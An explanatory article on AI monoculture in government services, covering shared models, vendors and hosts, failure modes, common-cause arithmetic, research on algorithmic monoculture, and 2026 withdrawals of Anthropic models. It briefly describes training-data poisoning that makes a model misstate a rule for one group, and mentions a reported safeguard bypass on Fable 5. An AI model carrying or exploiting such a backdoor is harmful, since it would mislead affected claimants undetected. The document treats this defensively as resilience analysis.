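# Model and vendor diversity as a defence against shared AI failure in government

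## Why many public services depend on the same AI models

Model and vendor diversity is the use of more than one AI model, or more than one supplier of models, so that a single failure does not reach every service at once. The models in question are mostly large language models, systems that learn from great quantities of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters. Few government departments train their own. They buy access from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and put a departmental name on what they build with it. Where many services come to depend on the same model, vendor or other component, the result is a monoculture. (A vendor is the company that develops a model or sells access to it. These can be two different companies: OpenAI develops the GPT models, and Microsoft sells access to them too.)

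### From a citizen's question to the training data

In an invented example, a claimant asks a benefits department's online assistant whether a new part-time job will change her payments. Her question first reaches the application, which is the web page she types into and the code behind it. The application searches the department's guidance for passages about earnings, attaches them to her question and adds standing instructions, such as to answer only from the guidance. It sends all of this to a gateway, which is software between services and models that routes requests, applies rules and keeps logs. The gateway might remove her National Insurance number before passing the request on.

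The model then produces the reply a fragment at a time, using billions of numerical settings, called weights, that its developer fixed during training. It runs on the machines of a cloud host, a company that rents out data-centre capacity. The weights depend on training data that the developer gathered long before the claimant asked anything and that nobody at the department has seen. Sometimes the developer started from a base model, a general model used to build several products, and trained it further on narrower material such as benefits law. Faults in the base model can then carry over into the adapted model.

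A housing-advice chatbot that a council buys from a private firm may depend on the same systems as another public service's chatbot, even if the two have different names, designs and contracts. A procurement officer who only counted brands would miss this. Both chatbots may call the same model, or they may call competing models that run in the same data centre or are reached through the same government gateway. Their suppliers may also have licensed the same application software. Even if the software, models and hosts are separate, the two models may have learnt from the same web pages, or one may have learnt from text that the other generated.

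Real services have the same structure. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers jobseekers an "AI work assistant". According to DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy*, the assistant uses Anthropic's Claude models, hosted on Amazon's Bedrock service in accounts that DWP controls. Anthropic has also announced a Claude-powered assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with employment. This may be the same project under another name.

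Humphrey, a set of AI tools for British civil servants, is a clearer case of differently named tools relying on one model family. The Guardian's June 2025 report *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* found that three of the tools, Consult, Lex and Parlex, used OpenAI's GPT models. A fourth, Redbox, was a general chat tool that could use GPT, Claude or Google's Gemini. The government has since retired it.

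### An argument from farming

The worry about monoculture is older than language models, and the term comes from agriculture. Genetically identical plants have the same weaknesses, so a disease that can infect one can infect the whole field, and the neighbour's field too if it was sown with the same variety. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists for an American industry association, applied this idea to software. It argued that nearly all end users' computers relied on one operating system, Microsoft's, and therefore had the same vulnerabilities worldwide. According to EDRi, a European digital-rights organisation, the report said that avoiding this was "just as reasonable and obvious as avoiding monoculture in farming" and called for government intervention because competition policy and security policy had become entangled.

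The comparison was disputed immediately. When Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, extended it by claiming that the richest ecosystems are the most diverse, the journal introduced his article with a note about heated discussion over whether software monocultures existed at all. The analogy is also inexact in two ways, which have opposite effects on the risk. Engineers can repair software overnight, while farmers can't repair a standing crop. But software also faces attackers who choose their targets, and a flaw is more useful to them the more machines share it.

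In autumn 2026, a flaw in one shared component, the programming language PHP, led to interruptions in dozens of British government services. Almost 70% of websites use PHP, according to the internet company Cloudflare. A minister told the House of Lords that 32 government services were unavailable and four were partly unavailable, largely because of precautions while staff applied updates, according to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*. Downing Street said that no large public-facing critical service was affected, and that being offline did not mean a service had been hacked.

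### Four kinds of diversity

An operating system is one layer. The benefits assistant has at least five, so "use something different" needs to be more precise.

Model diversity means that services run on different models, even if the same company makes them. A department might use one Anthropic model for its claimants' assistant and another for drafting letters. This helps when a defect affects only one of the two models.

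Vendor diversity means using models from different companies. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, runs a platform called USAi that offers chat, coding and summarising tools. It opened in August 2025 with models from Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google, according to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* All six vendors' models are reached through the same platform, so a fault in it could cut users off from all six at once.

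A model's lineage is its base model, its training data, and any other models whose outputs it was trained on. If two vendors each adapt the same free base model, a buyer who uses both gets vendor diversity but very little lineage diversity. Lineage diversity is much greater when separate companies train their models from scratch on data they gathered separately. Even then, large language models usually share some lineage, because their developers draw on much of the same public web.

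Diversity of legal jurisdiction means that no single country's law governs all the vendors and hosts. A British department could get it by pairing an American company's model with a French company's, on a French host. Not every AI developer is an option, however. In December 2026 the Foreign Office stated, in the written answer *China* (UK Parliament, 2026), that it does not make Chinese-developed open-weight generative models available to staff on its cloud platforms. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can run the model on their own machines. Beijing would find it hard to switch off such a model running on a British server, but a department may still object to the model's Chinese origin for other reasons.

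### How concentrated the dependence is

The largest published figure comes from the United States. GSA launched a programme called OneGov in April 2025 to negotiate software prices as if the whole government were one customer. In May 2026 a GSA official said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people (Government Executive, *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says*, 2026). By September GSA's figure for the AI agreements was roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

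These numbers measure availability rather than use. Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer who has written critically about the deals, notes that 3.4 million is somewhat more than the estimated size of the entire federal workforce. MeriTalk, a trade publication, gave nearly the same number for OneGov as a whole, which includes ordinary software. By contrast, Government Executive reported that several thousand employees had used USAi, the platform with several vendors' models. GSA's total also doesn't show how many people any one vendor reaches, but it does show that few decisions were involved, since each order opened access to about 28,000 people on average.

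In Britain, the Cabinet Office has disclosed that ten of eleven AI tools use US companies' models, Computer Weekly reported in November 2026. This figure classifies the tools by the nationality of their model supplier, which bears directly on jurisdiction but doesn't show how many different models the ten tools use. The Humphrey tools suggest a good deal of overlap.

Cloud hosting is also concentrated in a few companies. About 95% of UK central and local public bodies spent money with the largest cloud companies in 2023/24 (The Next Web, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, estimates that Amazon and Microsoft provide up to 80% of the cloud services the government buys, but says officials do not know the exact share (The Straits Times, *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians*).

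Computer Weekly's *Data dive* tried to map this dependence using the public internet records of 19 government departments and 10 councils. It found 2,823 connections to infrastructure, including 466 to Microsoft, 264 to Google and 137 to Amazon. Another 1,894 led to infrastructure that it classed as the government's own or local, but the American companies often supplied access to it, such as email gateways and login checks, and 28 of the 29 bodies were exposed to US law through their suppliers. Microsoft tended to handle traffic and identity, while Google tended to verify domains and log-ins. A body that uses both may therefore be stopped by a failure at either one, because neither is a backup for the other. The survey covered the email and web infrastructure that supports AI services, and provides little evidence about the models themselves.

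### Why officials choose the same products

The first reason is price. According to Garland, in August 2025 the whole US executive branch got access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency each, and to Gemini for 47 cents. OpenAI's next agreement, due to start in October 2026, gives agencies 50% off metered use with no minimum order. In Britain, a senior official speaking under a changed name in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* said that Microsoft bundled its Copilot assistant into existing Office subscriptions for a price rise of roughly 6%. When an assistant already comes with Office, any second product looks like an extra expense. Garland worries that such offers end in lock-in, a dependence that makes leaving so costly that a buyer stays when it would rather switch.

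Security approval also encourages departments to use the same models. DSIT's *Redbox*, the UK technology department's official record of the tool, states that civil servants previously had no language-model product they could use for material up to the "official sensitive" classification, and that the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT. Ministers still say that staff get tools that have passed the appropriate security checks and have approval for official use, according to a June 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026). Once one product has been approved, the next team can reuse much of the work, while a rival product has to start again. There is a real argument for standardising, because one model that specialists have examined thoroughly may well be safer than three that nobody had time to examine.

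Training and simpler contracting also encourage agencies to choose the same vendors. Google Cloud agreed in July 2025 to train British civil servants free of charge, an arrangement that *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports with disapproval. OpenAI's agreement with GSA also includes training. In *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*, GSA credits OneGov with standard contract terms and less paperwork for agencies. A small agency with two contracting staff will give that benefit more weight than statistical arguments about correlated failure.

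Each of these choices is sensible for the department that makes it, but when many departments make the same choice, they create a danger that no single department budgets for.

### Four ways a shared model can fail

If the benefits assistant and a dozen other services share a model, they can fail together in four ways, and a remedy for one kind of failure may be useless against another.

| Failure | What the claimant meets | What a second model must not share |
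|---|---|---|
| Outage: a component stops working | An error page or a long wait | The host, gateway or vendor that went down |
| Design flaw: the model works as its developer built it, and is wrong | A fluent wrong answer, repeated to others in her position | The lineage, or the instructions, behind the mistake |
| Compromise: someone has deliberately corrupted the model, its data or the software around it | Often nothing unusual, until the attacker's conditions occur | The corrupted data, model or software |
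| Withdrawal: a vendor or a government ends access | No service, from a date that someone else chose | The vendor, and any government able to give it orders |

Claimants who cannot log in to a public service often cannot tell why. In November 2026 an attack on DWP led to some of its online services going offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). The services were taken offline as a precaution, but to someone trying to log in this looked like an outage. The government said that regular benefit and pension payments continued. The reported target was the department's systems, not an AI model that it used, so a standby model from another vendor would not have helped.

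Outages and withdrawals are easy to notice. With a design flaw, the service keeps running and its answers read well, so the error may surface only after enough claimants have appealed. A compromise can be harder still to notice because the attacker wants it hidden. For example, an attacker might plant false material in the training data so that the model misstates one rule for one group of people and answers everyone else correctly.

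Withdrawal used to be the most hypothetical of the four. In mid-2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all users, according to the technology lawyers Tumbridge and Peake. A customer that had split its work between the two would have had model diversity but still lost access to both. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, a July 2026 report by the Commons science committee discussed this case and later limits on access to OpenAI's newest models, and concluded that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology. A British department that relied on Anthropic's newest models and kept OpenAI's newest in reserve would have had a backup during the first restriction, but would then have been affected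 by the second.

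## How one fault becomes many failures

Spreading services over several models changes how many services fail together, but it doesn't make any of those models less likely to fail. Whether this is worth paying for depends on how the total harm grows as more services fail at once.

### Twenty services, one model or four

Suppose a government runs twenty services, and each year there is a 2% chance that an attacker compromises a given model. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Every service that uses a compromised model has to stop. In one version of this government, all twenty services use the same model. In the other, four models serve five services each, and a compromise of one model does not make a compromise of another more likely.

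On average, the two governments lose the same number of services. The government with one model has a 2% chance each year of losing all twenty services, which averages 0.4 services a year. In the government with four models, each model has a 2% chance of taking down five services, which also averages 0.4 a year (4 × 0.02 × 5).

The losses are distributed differently, though. The government with one model has a failure in 2% of years, while the government with four has at least one failure in 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, of years. A minister judged on the number of incidents would therefore prefer the single model. But with four models, the chance that all twenty services stop in a given year falls from 2% to 0.02⁴, or 0.000016%, which is roughly one year in six million.

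Now suppose the government keeps enough trained clerks to run any five of the twenty services by hand, and that all failures in a year happen at once. If all the services share one model, a compromise leaves fifteen without cover, which works out to an average of 0.30 uncovered services a year. With four models, the clerks can cover the loss of any one, so claimants go without only when two or more fail together. The chance of exactly two failing is about 0.23% a year, and three or four failing is far rarer. The average number of uncovered services falls to about 0.012 a year, a twenty-fifth of the figure for the shared model.

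The clerks make the difference because they can absorb a small failure but not a large one. Call centres work the same way. If one assistant stops, its users can telephone, but if the tax, housing and benefits assistants all stop on the same morning, all their users ring at once. Diversity helps in cases like these, where harm grows faster than the number of services down. It helps little where harm is proportional to that number. If twenty letter-drafting tools stop and their users go back to typing, each stoppage wastes about the same number of hours whatever happens to the other nineteen, so the average loss is the same with one model or four. Diversity makes some harms more likely. If four models can all read the same case files, an attacker can leak the files by compromising any one of them.

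In this example, standardising on one well-examined model would match using four models on uncovered services only if extra testing cut the shared model's yearly risk from 2% to about 0.08%. A reduction that large would be hard to achieve. However, the comparison overstates the advantage of the four models because it assumes that they have nothing in common.

### When the models share a weakness

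Engineers call the failure of several components at once from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The simplest way to put one into a calculation is the beta factor, the share of each component's failure risk that comes from causes common to the whole group. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

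Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

where Q is a component's total chance of failure. The first term covers faults that strike one component alone, and the second covers faults that strike them all.

If β is 0.2, also an invented number, each model's 2% risk splits into 1.6% of its own and 0.4% shared with the other three. The shared risk might come from a tampered document that all four developers used in training, or from a flaw in the gateway.

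| | One shared model | Four independent models | Four models, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average services stopped per year | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that any service stops | 2% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Chance that all twenty stop | 2% | 0.000016% | 0.4% |
| Average services without cover | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.068 |

The chance of total failure is now about 25,000 times what it was with independent models, and nearly all of it comes from the shared 0.4%, which adding models can't reduce. The chance is 0.43% with two models and 0.40% with either four or twenty. The third and fourth models help with smaller failures, because with only two, each would carry ten services, and losing either would be more than the clerks could handle. But once a government that mainly fears total failure has two models, it should spend its money on finding out what they have in common. The case for standardising on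 one model is also stronger here, because a single shared model would match the four on uncovered services if its yearly risk fell to about 0.45%, which careful vetting might conceivably achieve.

The beta factor is crude because it assumes that either one component fails or all of them do. The NRC uses a finer method in its own plant models, with separate probabilities for two, three or more components failing together, and recommends the beta factor mainly where information about common causes is scarce. Such information is scarce for software, and Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted the approach to software in digital control systems because they lacked the operating records to estimate the parameters. Researchers have measured how often language models err on the same questions, but that isn't a rate of shared compromise,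 so the 0.2 is only a placeholder.

Nuclear practice is more useful as a guide to what counts as shared. The US standard for these assessments lists service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. A footnote in the handbook reads: "A different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design." At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, some backup feedwater pumps had electric motors and others had steam turbines, but pumps of both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. In a set of AI services, the equivalent of packing might be standing instructions that one team copied from another. The NRC's data for 2006 to 2020 contain no comparable event across diverse backup feedwater pumps, so having two kinds of drive was probably still worthwhile.

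### How a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse

In the twenty-service example, a failed model stops the service. With many other faults, the model keeps scoring applications but is wrong about the same people wherever it runs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves, for a simple hiring market, that a shared model can leave everyone worse off even when it is more accurate than what it replaced.

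In their set-up, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself, imperfectly and independently of the other firm, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The measure of success is the total quality of the two people hired.

The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must be better on average than the second person on that list. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate method, because that rival leaves stronger candidates behind.

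If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as a firm's own judgement, the firm that hires second would rather rank candidates itself when its rival has used the algorithm. The same algorithm would give it the second name on the rival's list, while a fresh ranking might put someone better at the top. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well using it or ranking for itself. If both firms use it at that point, each does only as well as if it had ranked for itself while its rival used the algorithm. By the second condition, each would do better if both ranked for themselves, so their combined result would be better too. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm is better off adopting it whatever the other does, but their combined result is still worse than if neither had. This is a version of Braess's paradox, the finding that a new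 road can slow all the traffic.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error in the rankings. The two conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard mathematical description of noisy rankings. In another, Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking has no effect, and the best choice is always the most accurate ranking available. With certain errors and fifteen candidates, a firm can do better by copying its competitor. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small, at about 4% of total quality in an example with three candidates, and 0.551 against 0.552 per firm in an example with three firms. They can be larger in other constructed cases, but a much more accurate algorithm is still worth sharing. The result is important because these losses can occur without anything going wrong, such as an attack or a sudden change in conditions, so nobody has an incident to investigate.

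### The same person refused everywhere

The theorem concerns the quality of the choices, not the harm to a person whom every decision-maker turns down for the same mistaken reason. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenisation". They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected by chance, given each system's error rate. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. If three services each make errors on 10% of people, 0.1% would suffer all three errors by chance. If the real figure is 0.5%, the measure is 5.

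The researchers first tested whether sharing training data makes models' errors overlap more. Using records of German loans and American census responses, among others, they trained sets of small models on different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models in a set either all learnt from the same people's records or each learnt from a separate sample of the same source. Sharing the records generally increased the overlap, though not in every comparison. Error rates were almost identical either way, so an evaluation of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. On the census data, the overlap was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, where it was close to chance. An audit that compares average results by race could therefore pass a set of systems that repeatedly fail the same person.

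Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the effect of shared base models. They expected failures to overlap most among systems that kept most of a common base model unchanged, and least among systems trained from scratch. But when the systems had to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, those trained from scratch overlapped most. The researchers suspect that these systems had learnt the quirks of one small collection of photographs, while the base model had seen far more varied images. On text, the systems that left the base model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top overlapped most, as predicted. However, adjusting all of the base model's weights gave about as much overlap as adjusting fewer than 0.1% of them.

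The models in these experiments were small and old by today's standards, and they sorted text and images into categories, whereas a benefits assistant writes answers. The results therefore don't show how far two departments' assistants would mislead the same claimant. They are still evidence against assuming that systems with the same base model always fail the same people, or that training models separately always prevents this.

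Why the overlap is wrong, and not merely unlucky, is the subject of Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. Kathleen Creel is a philosopher and Deborah Hellman a legal scholar, and they begin with a concession. If one employer uses a screening tool that rejects people for a senseless reason, it does those people no wrong by being senseless. The employer is pursuing its own interests badly, and it has no duty to strangers to pursue them well. (Rejecting someone for her race is wrong, but for another reason.)

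The position changes when many employers use the same tool. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in the training data happened to be poor employees, and the tool rejects other Williams graduates as a result. If one firm uses the tool, they lose one job, but if most firms use it, it could shut them out of much of the labour market. Exclusion on that scale does serious harm, so it needs a justification, and a senseless rule has none. The tool might repeatedly misjudge the same individuals and still pass the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups.

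Creel and Hellman favour breaking up monopolies in screening software, but doubt that this would be enough. Competing firms often train on the same few datasets, especially where data are expensive, as in medicine. Image classifiers from rival teams, all trained on one well-known collection of pictures, made similar mistakes about animals shown against unusual backgrounds. Creel and Hellman would therefore also add some randomness to decisions, so that one quirk doesn't determine the outcome of every case.

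### The case for monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that much of this worry is mistaken. Raghavan also co-wrote the theorem about the two firms. The paper is mainly about hiring, and its central point is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the number of algorithms. If twelve people apply for ten jobs, two will go without, however the employers choose. Even when every firm uses the same ranking, a candidate rejected by one can still be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the runner-up is first in line at the next.

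They accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed mark, more people would get work with many algorithms than with one. But they reply that this assumes an economy with more jobs.

A single biased algorithm may be more likely than ninety different ones to shut out a whole social group, since the ninety are unlikely to all share the bias. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out without coming last on anyone's list. Someone whom all ninety algorithms rank second can end up jobless if each ranks a different person first. Monoculture is more dangerous if we know that every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. If we know that none is, a single algorithm can't shut out an entire group, while a mixture still might. They add that bias is easier to find and remove when one algorithm's ranking directly determines the result.

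A shared algorithm need not leave the same people unemployed every year, as critics fear, because a decent one responds to new qualifications and recent work. Having several algorithms doesn't guarantee turnover either. Suppose two firms each hire their top choice from three candidates. One ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so neither hires B. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still isn't hired.

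They find considerations on both sides when comparing how much power people have to improve their own chances under many algorithms and under one. When there are many, sending more applications improves a person's chances, which favours applicants with money and time. When there is only one, everybody can try to game the same algorithm, though one that averaged several assessments would be harder to game.

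The objections to a shared algorithm that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously concern information. Several independent judgements contain more information than one, and using separate algorithms also means trying out people whom a single algorithm would never select. If a shared algorithm underrates someone early and nobody hires her, there is no evidence to correct the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that when users always pick what currently looks best, a shared system is more likely than several separate ones to miss the best option over a long enough period. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms also did better than a single algorithm of the same quality.

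They propose combining the algorithms. In the simulations, a single system that averaged all the separate assessments chose better candidates than either the ordinary shared algorithm or the separate ones, although the separate ones came close. They admit that combining may be impractical, since someone still has to build all the separate assessments and supply their data. They also doubt that real algorithms are independent enough to deliver all the benefits the theory predicts, and they expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom everyone else overlooks.

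### One state instead of many employers

The reply about exclusion works because jobs are limited and each goes to one person, as Hedden and Raghavan themselves say. Film juries can all honour the same actor, so a shared ranking there would probably exclude more people. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice, which are structured differently from hiring, to future work.

Many state decisions are more like the fixed mark than the job market. Everyone who meets the conditions for a disability benefit, for example, is entitled to it. If a model wrongly scores a claimant as ineligible, nobody else receives her money, and she has no other benefits agency to try. The exclusion objection still applies in such cases. It is much weaker where the state hands out a fixed number of things, such as council homes, school places or research grants, because the same number of people go without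 whether or not the model is shared, though perhaps not the same people.

The arithmetic of the twenty services also applies to a single claimant. Suppose she is entitled to four benefits and has no other income, and the model behind each benefit has a 2% chance of misreading her circumstances. If all four benefits use the same model and it repeats the same error each time, she has a 2% chance of losing all four. With four independent models, she has a 7.8% chance of losing at least one, but almost no chance of losing all four. Most people can cope better with losing one payment than with losing their whole income, so the harm grows faster than the number of refusals.

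*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) uses the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck to identify where shared failure matters most. A bottleneck is a decision point that people must pass to reach other opportunities. It is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects, and the more absolutely it bars those who fail. The case for a second route is therefore stronger for a model that checks identity for every online service than for one that decides on parking permits. Both are strict, but the identity check affects access to nearly everything.

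Model diversity can conflict with equal treatment, because two people with identical circumstances may get different answers if two offices assess the same benefit with different models. Creel and Hellman see little force in that complaint against a private employer, but they limit their argument to fields without set criteria for decisions. They also make an exception for criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty to be accurate. A benefits agency applies criteria written in law, so it is more like a court than a private employer. It wrongs a claimant if it refuses her in error even once, and her result shouldn't depend on which office handles her file. An appeal may well repeat a mistake if it uses the same model that made it. Model diversity therefore makes more sense between different benefits, or between the first decision and the appeal, than between claimants for the same benefit.

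The other arguments also change when there is one decision-maker. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem still applies to two departments recruiting from the same applicants, but not directly to eligibility decisions, where one award doesn't leave fewer for others. Competition no longer offers reassurance, because no rival agency profits from finding eligible people the state's model missed. Combining several models is more realistic than in a labour market, since a government can order its departments to do it. Missing evidence is still a problem, because fraud teams that investigate only the claims a shared model flags will never learn which fraudulent claims the model misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged claims would help, whether the teams use one model or several.

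Hedden and Raghavan's defence concerns the quality and fairness of decisions, and barely addresses sabotage or outages. Averaging four models might improve a government's decisions, but it wouldn't keep services running if a shared gateway failed.

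## Cases in which one model, vendor or component affected many services

In the clearest recent cases of public bodies losing a shared model, the model was withdrawn. Attackers have also reached software and hosts that many AI services share. Two older cases, involving a hospital prediction model and a security update, show how an honest mistake spreads.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

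In early 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its Claude models ran on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded terms that allowed every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump announced that federal agencies must stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Governments usually apply that label to foreign adversaries, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026).

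According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the measures required all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's technology and banned defence contractors from any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

Reports differ on who had six months to stop using Anthropic's products. O'Brien and Toropin wrote that most agencies had to stop at once and that only the Pentagon had six months, because Claude was already part of military platforms. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* described a six-month phase-out for agencies generally. The Pentagon's chief information officer later gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

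Several civilian agencies acted immediately anyway. GSA took Anthropic off its USAi platform and its main list of approved suppliers. The State Department said it was taking immediate steps to comply. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff only in December, under the $1 OneGov deal. An official there told employees that the department was disabling Claude but would keep their history.

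FedScoop also found that Commerce Department staff used Claude for reports and charts, and that a national laboratory was testing it for coding. These are internal tools like the letter-drafting ones in the twenty-service example, so the harm probably grew roughly in proportion to the number of tools lost. The potential harm was greater at the Pentagon because Claude was part of its operational systems.

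Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures in late March, about four weeks after Trump announced them. She barred them permanently on 27 August, ruling that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it proper notice, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. She also found that the designation violated the statute Hegseth had invoked, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The government won on a few points, including the claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

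Anthropic lost the Washington case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. This law defines a supply chain risk more loosely, as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held, by two votes to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The majority said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and didn't accuse the company of bad faith, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

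In late November 2026, the government-wide ban was void but the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic stood. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

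Neither ruling requires anyone to buy Claude. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, Lin said her order didn't stop the government from lawfully giving the work to another company. An agency that replaced Claude in March therefore had no duty to bring it back, so lifting the ban would not necessarily restore the services that had depended on it.

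The Pentagon exclusion also affects companies that never bought directly from Anthropic. Contractors may not use Anthropic's products in performing covered contracts, but The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether this includes a payroll or personnel system with Claude inside it, or a general office tool from another supplier. Because the answer is unclear, some contractors may remove Claude altogether, which requires first finding where it is used. The Pentagon preferred to stop using Claude entirely rather than check each system's use of it, and the appeals court accepted that such a review would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty.

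Vendor diversity would have helped, but switching between Claude models was useless because the order covered them all. A US agency with a tested standby from another company could have moved its work there, and USAi users had other vendors' models on the same platform. Customs and Border Protection already had more than one vendor for summarising documents, though a second contract is only useful if the second model can do the same work.

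But a contract term caused this withdrawal, and other vendors may have similar terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested at the time that most of the field shared Anthropic's limits. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If agencies enforced it strictly, two vendors with similar usage policies could lose their contracts for the same reason. An agency choosing a standby should compare the vendors' terms of use as well as their models.

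The National Law Review warns that the appeals court's reasoning could extend the risk to any supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying or send out software updates. That would include nearly every company that sells access to a hosted model. This is a lawyer's reading of the ruling, and the government has not announced any plan to use it that way.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

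A US export-control order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the models. Anthropic said the order concerned a possible way around the safeguards that restrict Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, and that the problem was narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular AI model.

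Anthropic cut off every customer because it couldn't reliably check a user's nationality at the moment of use, GovConWire reported. Breaking the order would have brought financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order restricted only some users and wouldn't have barred an American agency with only American staff from using the models, but that agency could still have lost access.

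Officials and company executives said the Pentagon and other American agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a suspension for every customer, unless those agencies had separate arrangements. It also means agencies were using Anthropic's models months after Trump told them to stop, though Lin had suspended the ban by then.

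The European Commission had only recently gained access to the models, and said it was assessing what the order meant for it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among cybersecurity and technology businesses, at a time when companies hoped to use such models to find and fix flaws in their software. The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption, and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

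Fable 5's suspension lasted nineteen days. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on both models and that Fable 5 would return the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had spent the time working with the company on what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Fable's "alignment" with American interests. According to RANE (2026), the restored Fable 5 would fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A department that had tested Fable 5 in May would therefore have needed to repeat at least some of its tests in July.

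Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so customers could have switched to an older model from the same vendor. That option did not help anyone under the February order. Greenberg Traurig notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5, so using both added little diversity.

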